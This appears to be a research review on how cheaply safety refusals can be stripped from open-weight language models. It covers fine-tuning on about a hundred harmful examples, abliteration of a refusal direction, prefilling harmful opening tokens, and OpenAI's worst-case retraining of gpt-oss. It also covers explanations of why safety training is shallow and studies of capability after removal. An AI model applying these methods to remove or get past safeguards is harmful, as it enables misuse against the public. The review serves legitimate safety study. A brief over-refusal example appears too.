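Comparing the cost of removal with the cost of the safety training would be fairer in one respect, because that training is the part an attacker undoes. Nobody outside Meta can put a dollar figure on it, but Yang and colleagues list the number of safety examples behind several of the models they attacked. Llama 2-Chat had about 100,000 and Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, had about 200,000. A hundred examples were enough to undo the safety training in either model. Henderson and colleagues name this asymmetry as a subject for further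 research.

The ratio of removal cost to training cost is more useful for understanding Meta's position as a publisher than a thief's, because people who steal a model never intended to pay for its training. They care whether removal adds noticeably to the cost and risk of the theft, and a few hundred dollars would not.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The cost of removing refusals from a 70-billion-weight model seems to fall from $200 in the Lermen paper to $2.50 in the Volkov paper. Part of this drop is real, since fine-tuning software had improved and Llama 3 needed only 45 minutes. But the $200 covered generating the training examples as well as the GPU, while Volkov reused examples his colleagues had already made, so his figure leaves out the cost of making them.

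To prepare their data, Yang and colleagues generated thousands of questions and answers automatically, picked a varied hundred, then checked these by hand and corrected their grammar. Their figure of one GPU-hour excludes this work. The published prices also exclude failed attempts, which every team must have had. Volkov notes that abliteration, which needs no training run, still requires a search for the right settings. In Guo's experiments, using too few harmless examples had no effect, and using too many made the result worse for one small Gemma model, probably by damaging its ability to give any useful answer.

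Skilled labour is the largest cost that the "under $200" figure leaves out. If a team fails nine times for every success, ten runs at $200 cost $2,000, and an engineer working for two weeks at $100 an hour adds $8,000. The total of $10,000 is fifty times the advertised price but still less than 2% of the $552,960 for training. Removal is therefore still cheap after a generous allowance for labour and failed runs, although "under $200" understates what a newcomer would spend.

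Only the first person to remove refusals from an open-weight model has to pay for the training, because others can reuse the trained add-on, which Volkov puts at under 100 megabytes. Someone who steals a closed model has to pay for the training themselves, because nobody else has had the weights to make an add-on they could download.

Most of the dollar figures come from people connected with Palisade Research, including Jeffrey Ladish, who had predicted a flood of spam after the LLaMA leak. They argue that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights. To prevent misuse, they kept their training examples and stripped models private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly. Their findings are more credible because Yang and colleagues, who work at different institutions and favour publishing weights, reported an even cheaper removal.

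### How far to trust the refusal counts

Several of these studies counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", a method that can both overcount and undercount them. Yang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes objected and then answered anyway, which a phrase search would record as a refusal. They used the search as a first filter and read the remaining replies themselves. Guo's retrained models objected before answering so often that a search for opening phrases would have missed most of the damage to their safety training.

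A phrase search can also make the opposite error and overstate an attack's success. Gade and colleagues describe "deflections", in which a model doesn't refuse but carries out a somewhat different request. A phrase search counts these as compliance. The team looked for them on a second list of 783 requests, which it had made because AdvBench was repetitive and missed many kinds of misuse. Three people first judged whether each reply was a refusal, without knowing which model had written it. The retrained model followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% in the hate speech category. To catch the deflections, one reader then rated how useful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages lay between 0.5 and 1, so the model did not always give full help even though it rarely refused.

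Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 replies from their 70B model, including those on copyright, and added any refusals that the phrase search had missed. Their count of 5 refusals in 783 replies includes these additions.

Phrase-matching has therefore not hidden many refusals, but it does make small differences meaningless. Gade's three readers disagreed about whether a response was a refusal in 3% of cases, which is more than the refusal rate their phrase search found for the retrained model. Ranking one method above another because they leave refusal rates of 0.6% and 2.1% would mostly reflect how refusals were counted.

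### Whether larger models cost more

Volkov's two models suggest that training time grows in proportion to model size. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, and the ordinary training took nine times as long. The number of examples need not grow with size, as Guo and colleagues used 1,000 for every open-weight model from 0.6 billion to 72 billion weights. After the altered training, their larger models kept slightly more safety on AdvBench. Llama 3.3 70B gave 47% safe replies against 34% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the 27-billion and 2-billion versions of Gemma 2 differed similarly. After training on unaltered harmless data, however, the larger models in both families lost more safety than the smaller ones, so size by itself does not seem to protect refusals.

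The largest open-weight models are far beyond this range. Russinovich lists GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, as approaching the strongest closed systems. Kimi K3 has forty times as many weights as Llama 3 70B. If Volkov's rule held at that size, removing Kimi K3's refusals would take 30 GPU-hours and cost about $100, not counting the training examples.

That estimate is probably too low, since a model this size no longer fits on one processor. Forkast, a trade news site, puts the Kimi K3 download at about 1.56 terabytes. The GPUs that Guo and colleagues used have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so it takes 12 of them to hold the weights, and more to train. The attacker has to rent them together and split the model across them, which takes more skill than running a short job on one machine. Russinovich's "minutes on consumer hardware" cannot describe a model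 this large, and the largest he tested had 122 billion weights. But Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word it processes, so the computing required grows more slowly than the file size.

A pessimistic estimate might assume 24 such GPUs for a full week, to allow for mistakes, at $4 an hour each, or about $16,000 (24 × 168 × $4). An ordinary hobbyist would hesitate to spend that much, but a company or a well-funded criminal group would not.

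Direct reports on models of this size are less careful than those on small ones. In *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, a LessWrong post, someone who had spent a little over a month on AI safety describes altering Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, until it answered questions from HarmBench "in extreme detail". This is one person's account of their own work and doesn't establish that the answers were correct, but it suggests that people outside established laboratories can alter such models. In some areas, there may also be little refusal to remove. According to Forkast, the unaltered Kimi K3 helped evaluators develop software exploits without any pushback.

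Larger models also give an attacker more dangerous capability for the money. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests on Llama 3 models of different sizes with their safeguards removed, in which larger models had greater dangerous capabilities. The versions with safeguards showed little of this difference because they refused dangerous requests.

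## Why a small change is enough to end refusals

Since 2024 researchers have offered three explanations of why a hundred examples can undo a model's safety training. Safety training may change little more than the opening words of an answer, refusals may depend on a small part of the network, or a model may drift back towards what it learned from most of its training data. All three could be true, because one concerns the text a model writes, another the numbers inside it and the third the data it was trained on. The original experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and later work has revised the explanations.

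### Refusals that last only a few words

Safety-trained models refuse in a few stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a model's safety comes from these openings.

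"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports an experiment in which the first words of base models' replies were written for them. With no set opening, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 14.4% when its reply had to start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase cut the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, and a base model has learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a refusal phrase likely at the start and changing almost nothing else.

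To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. Let *c* stand for the request plus the first *k* − 1 tokens of a reply, and *P*(*w* | *c*) for the probability that a model gives to *w* as the next token. The divergence between the two models at position *k* is

*D(k)* = Σ *P*chat(*w* | *c*) × log [*P*chat(*w* | *c*) / *P*base(*w* | *c*)],

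where the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as the chat model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token can only start a refusal or start an answer. At the first position, the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, so *D* = 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19 ≈ 2.65. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model splits its probability 55 to 45 between two words and the base model splits it evenly, so *D* is about 0.005.

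Real models showed a similar contrast. Qi and colleagues had a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that did not refuse write harmful answers to the 330 requests, then measured the divergence along those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model would continue much as the base model does. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means training a model to behave as people intend.

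"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer because of how developers train models. People who write example answers do not write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In the later stage, a scorer rates the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the scorer to penalise. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero and the model passes its tests, even if the second factor is still close to one.

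Anyone who runs a copy of a model can supply that first token. When the team started Llama 2-Chat 7B's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. This changes no weights, so a thief whose stolen model has shallow safety training can get past many refusals without training the model further.

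Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. The team trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions were most wrong on the first few tokens of the examples, so those tokens produced the largest corrections, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of its answers. In a further experiment, the team penalised large changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that the first few tokens matter, though a thief would leave the penalty out.

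"Shallow" describes the model's output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harmfulness grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but hardly appears at the words the model is writing. It appears when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examine the model's state there. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer while its internal state marks the content as harmful.

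### Refusals that depend on a small part of the network

A model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and updates the list at each layer. Researchers call a fixed pattern across the list a direction. The list can match a direction strongly, weakly or not at all, and many directions seem to correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as its language or whether its tone is positive.

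*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, refusals depended on one direction in the model's activations. Suppressing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because changing the direction could both reduce and induce refusals, this is stronger evidence that refusals depend on it than a correlation alone would be.

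Editing the weights can also make the suppression permanent, which is the basis of abliteration. The edit did little harm to general skills. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and Qwen 72B's went from 77.2% to 76.5%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, dropped consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects the models often refuse.

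The single direction did not account for all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals. On HarmBench, the edited 70B version gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests with its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Without the system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 62.9%. A thief can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one, but more than a third of attempts still failed. The edited Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78–79% of requests with or without its system prompt.

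Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for safety in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat. They separated the weights that matter only for refusing from those that also matter for ordinary answers. The safety-only weights made up about 3% of the total. Measured in ranks, the simple components that make up a matrix and that LoRA also uses, the share was about 2.5%. Removing this small share raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7B model.

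The team had to separate the weights needed for safety from those needed for ordinary answers. When it removed all the weights that scored highest for safety, including those that ordinary answers also relied on, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusing draws on general ability, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful. The team counted successes with a phrase search, so some may be poor answers from a damaged model.

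Freezing this small region during fine-tuning does not reliably preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary, harmless examples with 67% of its weights frozen, starting with those most important to safety. With ten training examples, attack success was 23%, down from 53% with nothing frozen. With 100 examples, it was 89%, down from 94%. The team suspects that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. The small region therefore explains why a direct edit works, but it is at best part of the reason that fine-tuning does.

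Later work has also complicated the picture of a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports whole families of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A family consists of every direction of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with each λ at least zero,

where the *b*'s are basic directions at right angles to one another. Geometrically this is a cone, and in every model tested the researchers found cones with up to five dimensions. Any direction inside the cone strengthens refusal. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found in each model may therefore be one of many that would have worked. They had presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, warned that it might not hold for larger or later models, and left open whether it stands for refusal or for something like "harm" or "danger".

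Models also refuse for different reasons, such as safety, lack of ability or a vague question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related ones close together. Yet strengthening any of these directions has much the same effect, which is to make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a shared core, plus smaller parts that shape the style of a particular refusal. Much of the original finding therefore still holds, since the shared core is a single target.

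Judging a request harmful and refusing it also appear to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) locates the judgement at the end of the user's request and the refusal at the formatting markers that follow it. Deleting those markers reduced the refusal rate from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2-Chat 7B. The two signals usually agree, but in a test designed to tell them apart, pushing a model along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects. So a model that has lost its refusals may still register that a request is harmful.

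### The pull of the pretraining data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) base their explanation on the amount of data used in each stage of training. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour during further training "elasticity".

Their theory treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store, so the compressed length shows how well the model fits the data. Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller safety data and *D*₃ the data that someone later uses for fine-tuning, and write |*D*| for the size of a dataset. Two ratios matter:

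*k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|, which is very large, and *l* = |*D*₃| / |*D*₂|, which is very small.

Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining data and the safety data, adjusted so that the two are comparable. The theorem is

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* × dγ₁/d*l*).

As the fine-tuning data grows, the model's fit to the safety data changes *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the size of each dataset corresponding to a spring's stiffness. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

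Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens and uses 100 million for safety training, so the ratio *k* is 10,000. Fine-tuning it on another 1 million tokens then worsens its fit to the pretraining data by 0.0001 bits per token, too little to notice. If the constant of proportionality is one, its fit to the safety data worsens by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 bit per token. Each token of a typical refusal becomes half as likely, and a ten-token refusal phrase becomes about a thousand times less likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

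The constant can greatly weaken this result. In the proof it is about 1/α², where α describes how evenly probability is spread over possible texts, and Ji and colleagues assume that α is large. If α is 10, the factor of 10,000 shrinks to 100, the safety data loses only 0.01 bits per token, and the ten-token refusal becomes about 7% less likely. The theorem therefore predicts a lopsided loss only when *k* is much bigger than α², and nobody has measured α for a real training set.

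The proof makes other idealised assumptions. It has the model learn from all three datasets together, whereas developers train in stages, and recent data can have more influence than its size suggests. It assumes that the datasets are independent and that probability in each follows the same Pareto distribution, in which a few items take a large share. It also assumes that every token is a 0 or a 1, and that the model captures the data perfectly down to some depth that increases with the model's size. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their work's main theoretical limitation.

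The formula applies to any small dataset, not only to safety data. Instruction training is also small compared with pretraining, yet models that lose their refusals usually keep following instructions. This is probably because an attacker's examples are themselves instructions with answers, so they reinforce instruction-following while training against refusal. The theory doesn't account for this effect of the examples' content.

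Ji and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning three Llama base models on successive thirds of a dataset and saving a copy after each third. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Training error was lower when later copies imitated earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

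In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster before levelling off. The early drop was steeper in larger versions of Qwen, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights behaved similarly in the film-review test. The effect therefore seems to be a general result of adding a little training on top of a lot, whether or not the content is harmful.

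### What more safety training would change

If safety training is shallow, more of the usual examples will not help much, because they all teach the model the same opening. A developer would have to train the model to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama 2-Chat 7B, using 256 harmful requests paired with answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%, and the model's general usefulness declined only slightly. The retrained model also lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, though in several cases less thoroughly.

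Newer safety training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that, on three models, suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. This should help against someone who writes the opening of the model's reply. There is less reason to expect it to help against someone who retrains the weights, since that person can train against late refusals as well as early ones.

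If refusals depend on a small part of the network, which weights safety training changes matters more than how much safety data it uses. Refusals that shared more weights with ordinary skills would be harder to remove without damaging the model. Wei and colleagues suggest using the share of safety-only weights to gauge how brittle a model's safety is. The later findings support this, and Russinovich notes that refusals with several directions are harder to remove than refusals with one. But he also notes that hobbyists already have versions of abliteration that remove several directions, and the freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning would remove refusals anyway.

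Elasticity gives the most pessimistic forecast. In the formula, ten times as much safety data makes *k* ten times smaller, which helps, but removing the imbalance would take nearly as much safety data as pretraining data. In the experiments, training on more safe examples made safety fall faster. Larger models with more pretraining should also lose their safety training more easily, but the evidence is mixed, since size had no consistent effect in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

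### The knowledge underneath

All three explanations imply that safety training hides a model's knowledge without deleting it. Teaching a model to refuse a question about explosives rewards the refusal and doesn't require the model to forget any chemistry. Forgetting might even make the model worse at refusing, because it uses what it knows to recognise dangerous requests.

Abliteration provides the clearest evidence that the harmful content was already in the weights. Arditi and colleagues needed examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, and the direction they suppressed is only a few thousand numbers long, too few to contain instructions for the many kinds of request that the edited models then answered. Fine-tuning is less conclusive because its examples could in principle teach something new, but the hundred examples that Yang and colleagues used were far too few to teach the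 models the new subjects in their test.

The divergence measurements support the same conclusion. Once a harmful answer is under way, a chat model's predictions are close to those of the base model, which was never trained to withhold anything. If safety training had deleted the chat model's knowledge of the subject, the chat model would continue the answer badly, and its predictions would differ more from the base model's.

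Refusals can survive under later training in the same way. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied chat models that other people had adapted for medicine, law and finance. Such adaptation can weaken refusals by accident. The researchers strengthened the original chat model's refusal direction in the adapted model, with no further training. In a medical version of Llama 2-Chat 7B, this cut the success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks from 31% to 4%. The medical model had already refused every harmful request put to it plainly, so the experiment repaired only a partial loss. It is less clear whether the method would work as well in a model that someone had deliberately stripped of refusals, and that person would have no reason to use it.

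## gpt-oss: what a model can do once its refusals are gone

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers measured how much harm the larger one could do if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The researchers considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so they retrained it themselves, as an attacker might, and tested the retrained versions.

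### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The team made two kinds of change. The first was meant to end refusals without changing what the model was able to do. They trained the model further, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and after some adjustment the model kept its score on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

To add capability, the team further trained two copies of the model, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. They trained the first to answer biology questions, search the web and comply with requests. They trained the second on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

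Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4.2 million, so even a $1 million attack would cost nearly a quarter as much. By comparison, the teams that only removed refusals in 2023 and 2024 each reported spending less than $200.

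OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had placed below High, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity.

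### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss-120b did on five biology tests, according to Wallace and colleagues and the model card.

| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is seldom written down | 80% (the experts' most common answers), 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Between the two |
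| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (OpenAI's expert baseline), 42% (median expert) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |

The released model scored about 0% on the long written answers because it refused to give them. This was the only one of the team's own biology tests on which it refused often. The others use harmless questions about skills a weapon-maker would also need, so removing refusals could do little to raise those scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology copy's improvement to removing its refusals and to web browsing. They also gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill, but it still fell short of the experts.

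The biology copy beat o3 by one point on the know-how questions and did worse on the other tests. That one-point lead is doubtful, since the model card, which used the release version, ranks o3 first on those questions. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. It was clearly ahead only on the unpublished procedures, where the original gpt-oss was also ahead. On four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

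The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, and they used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals on the long written answers. An attacker who retrained Kimi K2 with the same care might have closed some of the gap. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but the worst case for the other models is still unknown.

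The specially trained copy improved only slightly on professional-level cybersecurity challenges, within the margin of error, and finished three points behind o3. OpenAI also ran five simulated network attacks, in which a model must plan a break-in and carry it out in several steps. No model completed any of them unaided.

The released gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. The specially trained copy did not try it 74% of the time, and found something helpful only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing its software or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be acceptable to someone searching downloaded software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts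 on a live system would probably attract attention.

### OpenAI's decision and its reviewers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. Wallace and colleagues add that the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They give both findings as reasons for publishing the weights.

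They also point out a weakness in judging a release by the risk it adds. If each developer compares a new model only with the open models already available, open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, with no single release seeming to matter. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Before the release, OpenAI sought outside criticism of its method from SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training material on laboratory errors and created the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have seen online. It also reported refusals separately from failures of ability.

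OpenAI declined some recommendations, including one to apply its more elaborate testing methods to every test, because it expected little further gain. It also kept the published-procedures test, despite a recommendation to drop it for reflecting real laboratory risks imperfectly. The reviewers did not retrain the model themselves. OpenAI said it asked them to assess its methods and results instead because retraining took so many resources.

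METR (2025) published its own account of the review, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. OpenAI asked for one substantive cut, a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could take within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not consider actors with more funding than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

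METR's main criticism is that OpenAI has never published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Of its six urgent recommendations, METR considers five met and the one on this issue met only in part.

The missing criteria matter because the biology verdict was close. According to METR, o3 exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the published procedures. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passed that test would have counted as High, so the comparison with gpt-oss can reassure only readers who trust OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the High threshold.

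### Whether the gap widens with model size

OpenAI studied one model in depth. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025), compared ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The Llama models had 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and the Qwen models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers removed refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by abliteration, which they could not apply to the largest Llama model.

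They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate effective dangerous capability as

*E* = *a* × *c*,

where *a* is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and *c* is the share of dangerous open-ended questions that the model answers. They measure the two separately because WMDP's questions are mostly harmless in themselves and models rarely refuse them.

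On the biology questions, accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most released models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap (accuracy times the increase in compliance) would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the largest, about 1.5 times as large. But random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, so the smallest Llama is 30 points better than guessing and the largest is 60 points better. By that measure, the difference in knowledge is twofold, larger than the product suggests.

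The gap therefore widens with scale in both families. Among the released Llama models, only Llama 3.3 70B had an *E* above 0.05, because it answered many dangerous questions even with its safeguards in place. Removing the safeguards adds less to such a model, so a narrow safety gap can mean either that a model has little knowledge or that its safeguards were already weak.

*E* is a rough measure, because a model that can pick the right answer from four may still be unable to plan an experiment. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss did well on questions about biological know-how but poorly at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two scores overstates the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. They also note that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that they did not test models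 with tamper-resistant safeguards.

### What removal does to the quality of answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone gets past its refusals. They used questions with known answers, so that they did not have to judge whether instructions for a weapon were any good. They took school mathematics and biology questions that a model could already answer and taught the model to refuse them. They then used various attacks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were still right. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

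tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

"Accuracy before" is the score of the original model, which had not been trained to refuse. "Accuracy after" covers only the questions the attacked model answered, so a failed attack does not count as a wrong answer.

The largest losses in accuracy came from attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. One such attack cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. A larger Llama model lost a similar share, and harder mathematics did not consistently increase the loss. The team also reworded mathematics problems so that they seemed to concern crimes, which triggered the existing refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model. Jailbreaks got past those refusals more than 99% of the time in some cases, but the model lost up to 26% of its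 accuracy.

Fine-tuning the model to answer again largely preserved its accuracy on mathematics and biology. The result may slightly overstate how well fine-tuning preserves accuracy, because the retraining examples came from the subjects being tested. Still, it agrees with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss kept its GPQA score, and with the almost unchanged MMLU scores after the Llama 2 and Llama 3 experiments.

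Dombrowski and colleagues found a loss in answer quality that multiple-choice exams do not detect. They asked models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the written answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Abliterated models gave answers almost as good as the originals'.

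| Method | Model and task | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request with a second model | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics | Up to 91% of accuracy |
| Jailbreaks in general | Claude 3.5 Haiku, mathematics reworded to sound criminal | Up to 26% of accuracy |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics and biology | Little |
| Fine-tuning on a small set | Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion weights, written trivia answers | Usually 10 to 30 points, less in larger models |
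| Abliteration | Llama 3, 1 billion to 70 billion weights, written trivia answers | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b, graduate science exam | None after adjustment |

Someone with the weights can therefore avoid most of the jailbreak tax by choosing a method that reduces the model's quality only slightly or not at all. Careless fine-tuning can still damage a small model, but the evidence gives no reason to expect such damage to protect a large model from misuse.

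### How far the 2025 verdict holds in late 2026

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss adds little to what people can already download. That conclusion is stronger now than in 2025, because people can download better models. For the same reason, tests of gpt-oss can't show the worst case for the strongest open models of late 2026. Evidence from cybersecurity shows that those models are much more capable.

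The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on short hacking tasks and a closed model from November 2025 in longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Refusals were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

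AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that the model completed a simulated network attack on one attempt, which shows that it could do so but not how reliably. No model had finished any of OpenAI's 2025 simulations unaided, but those simulations were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

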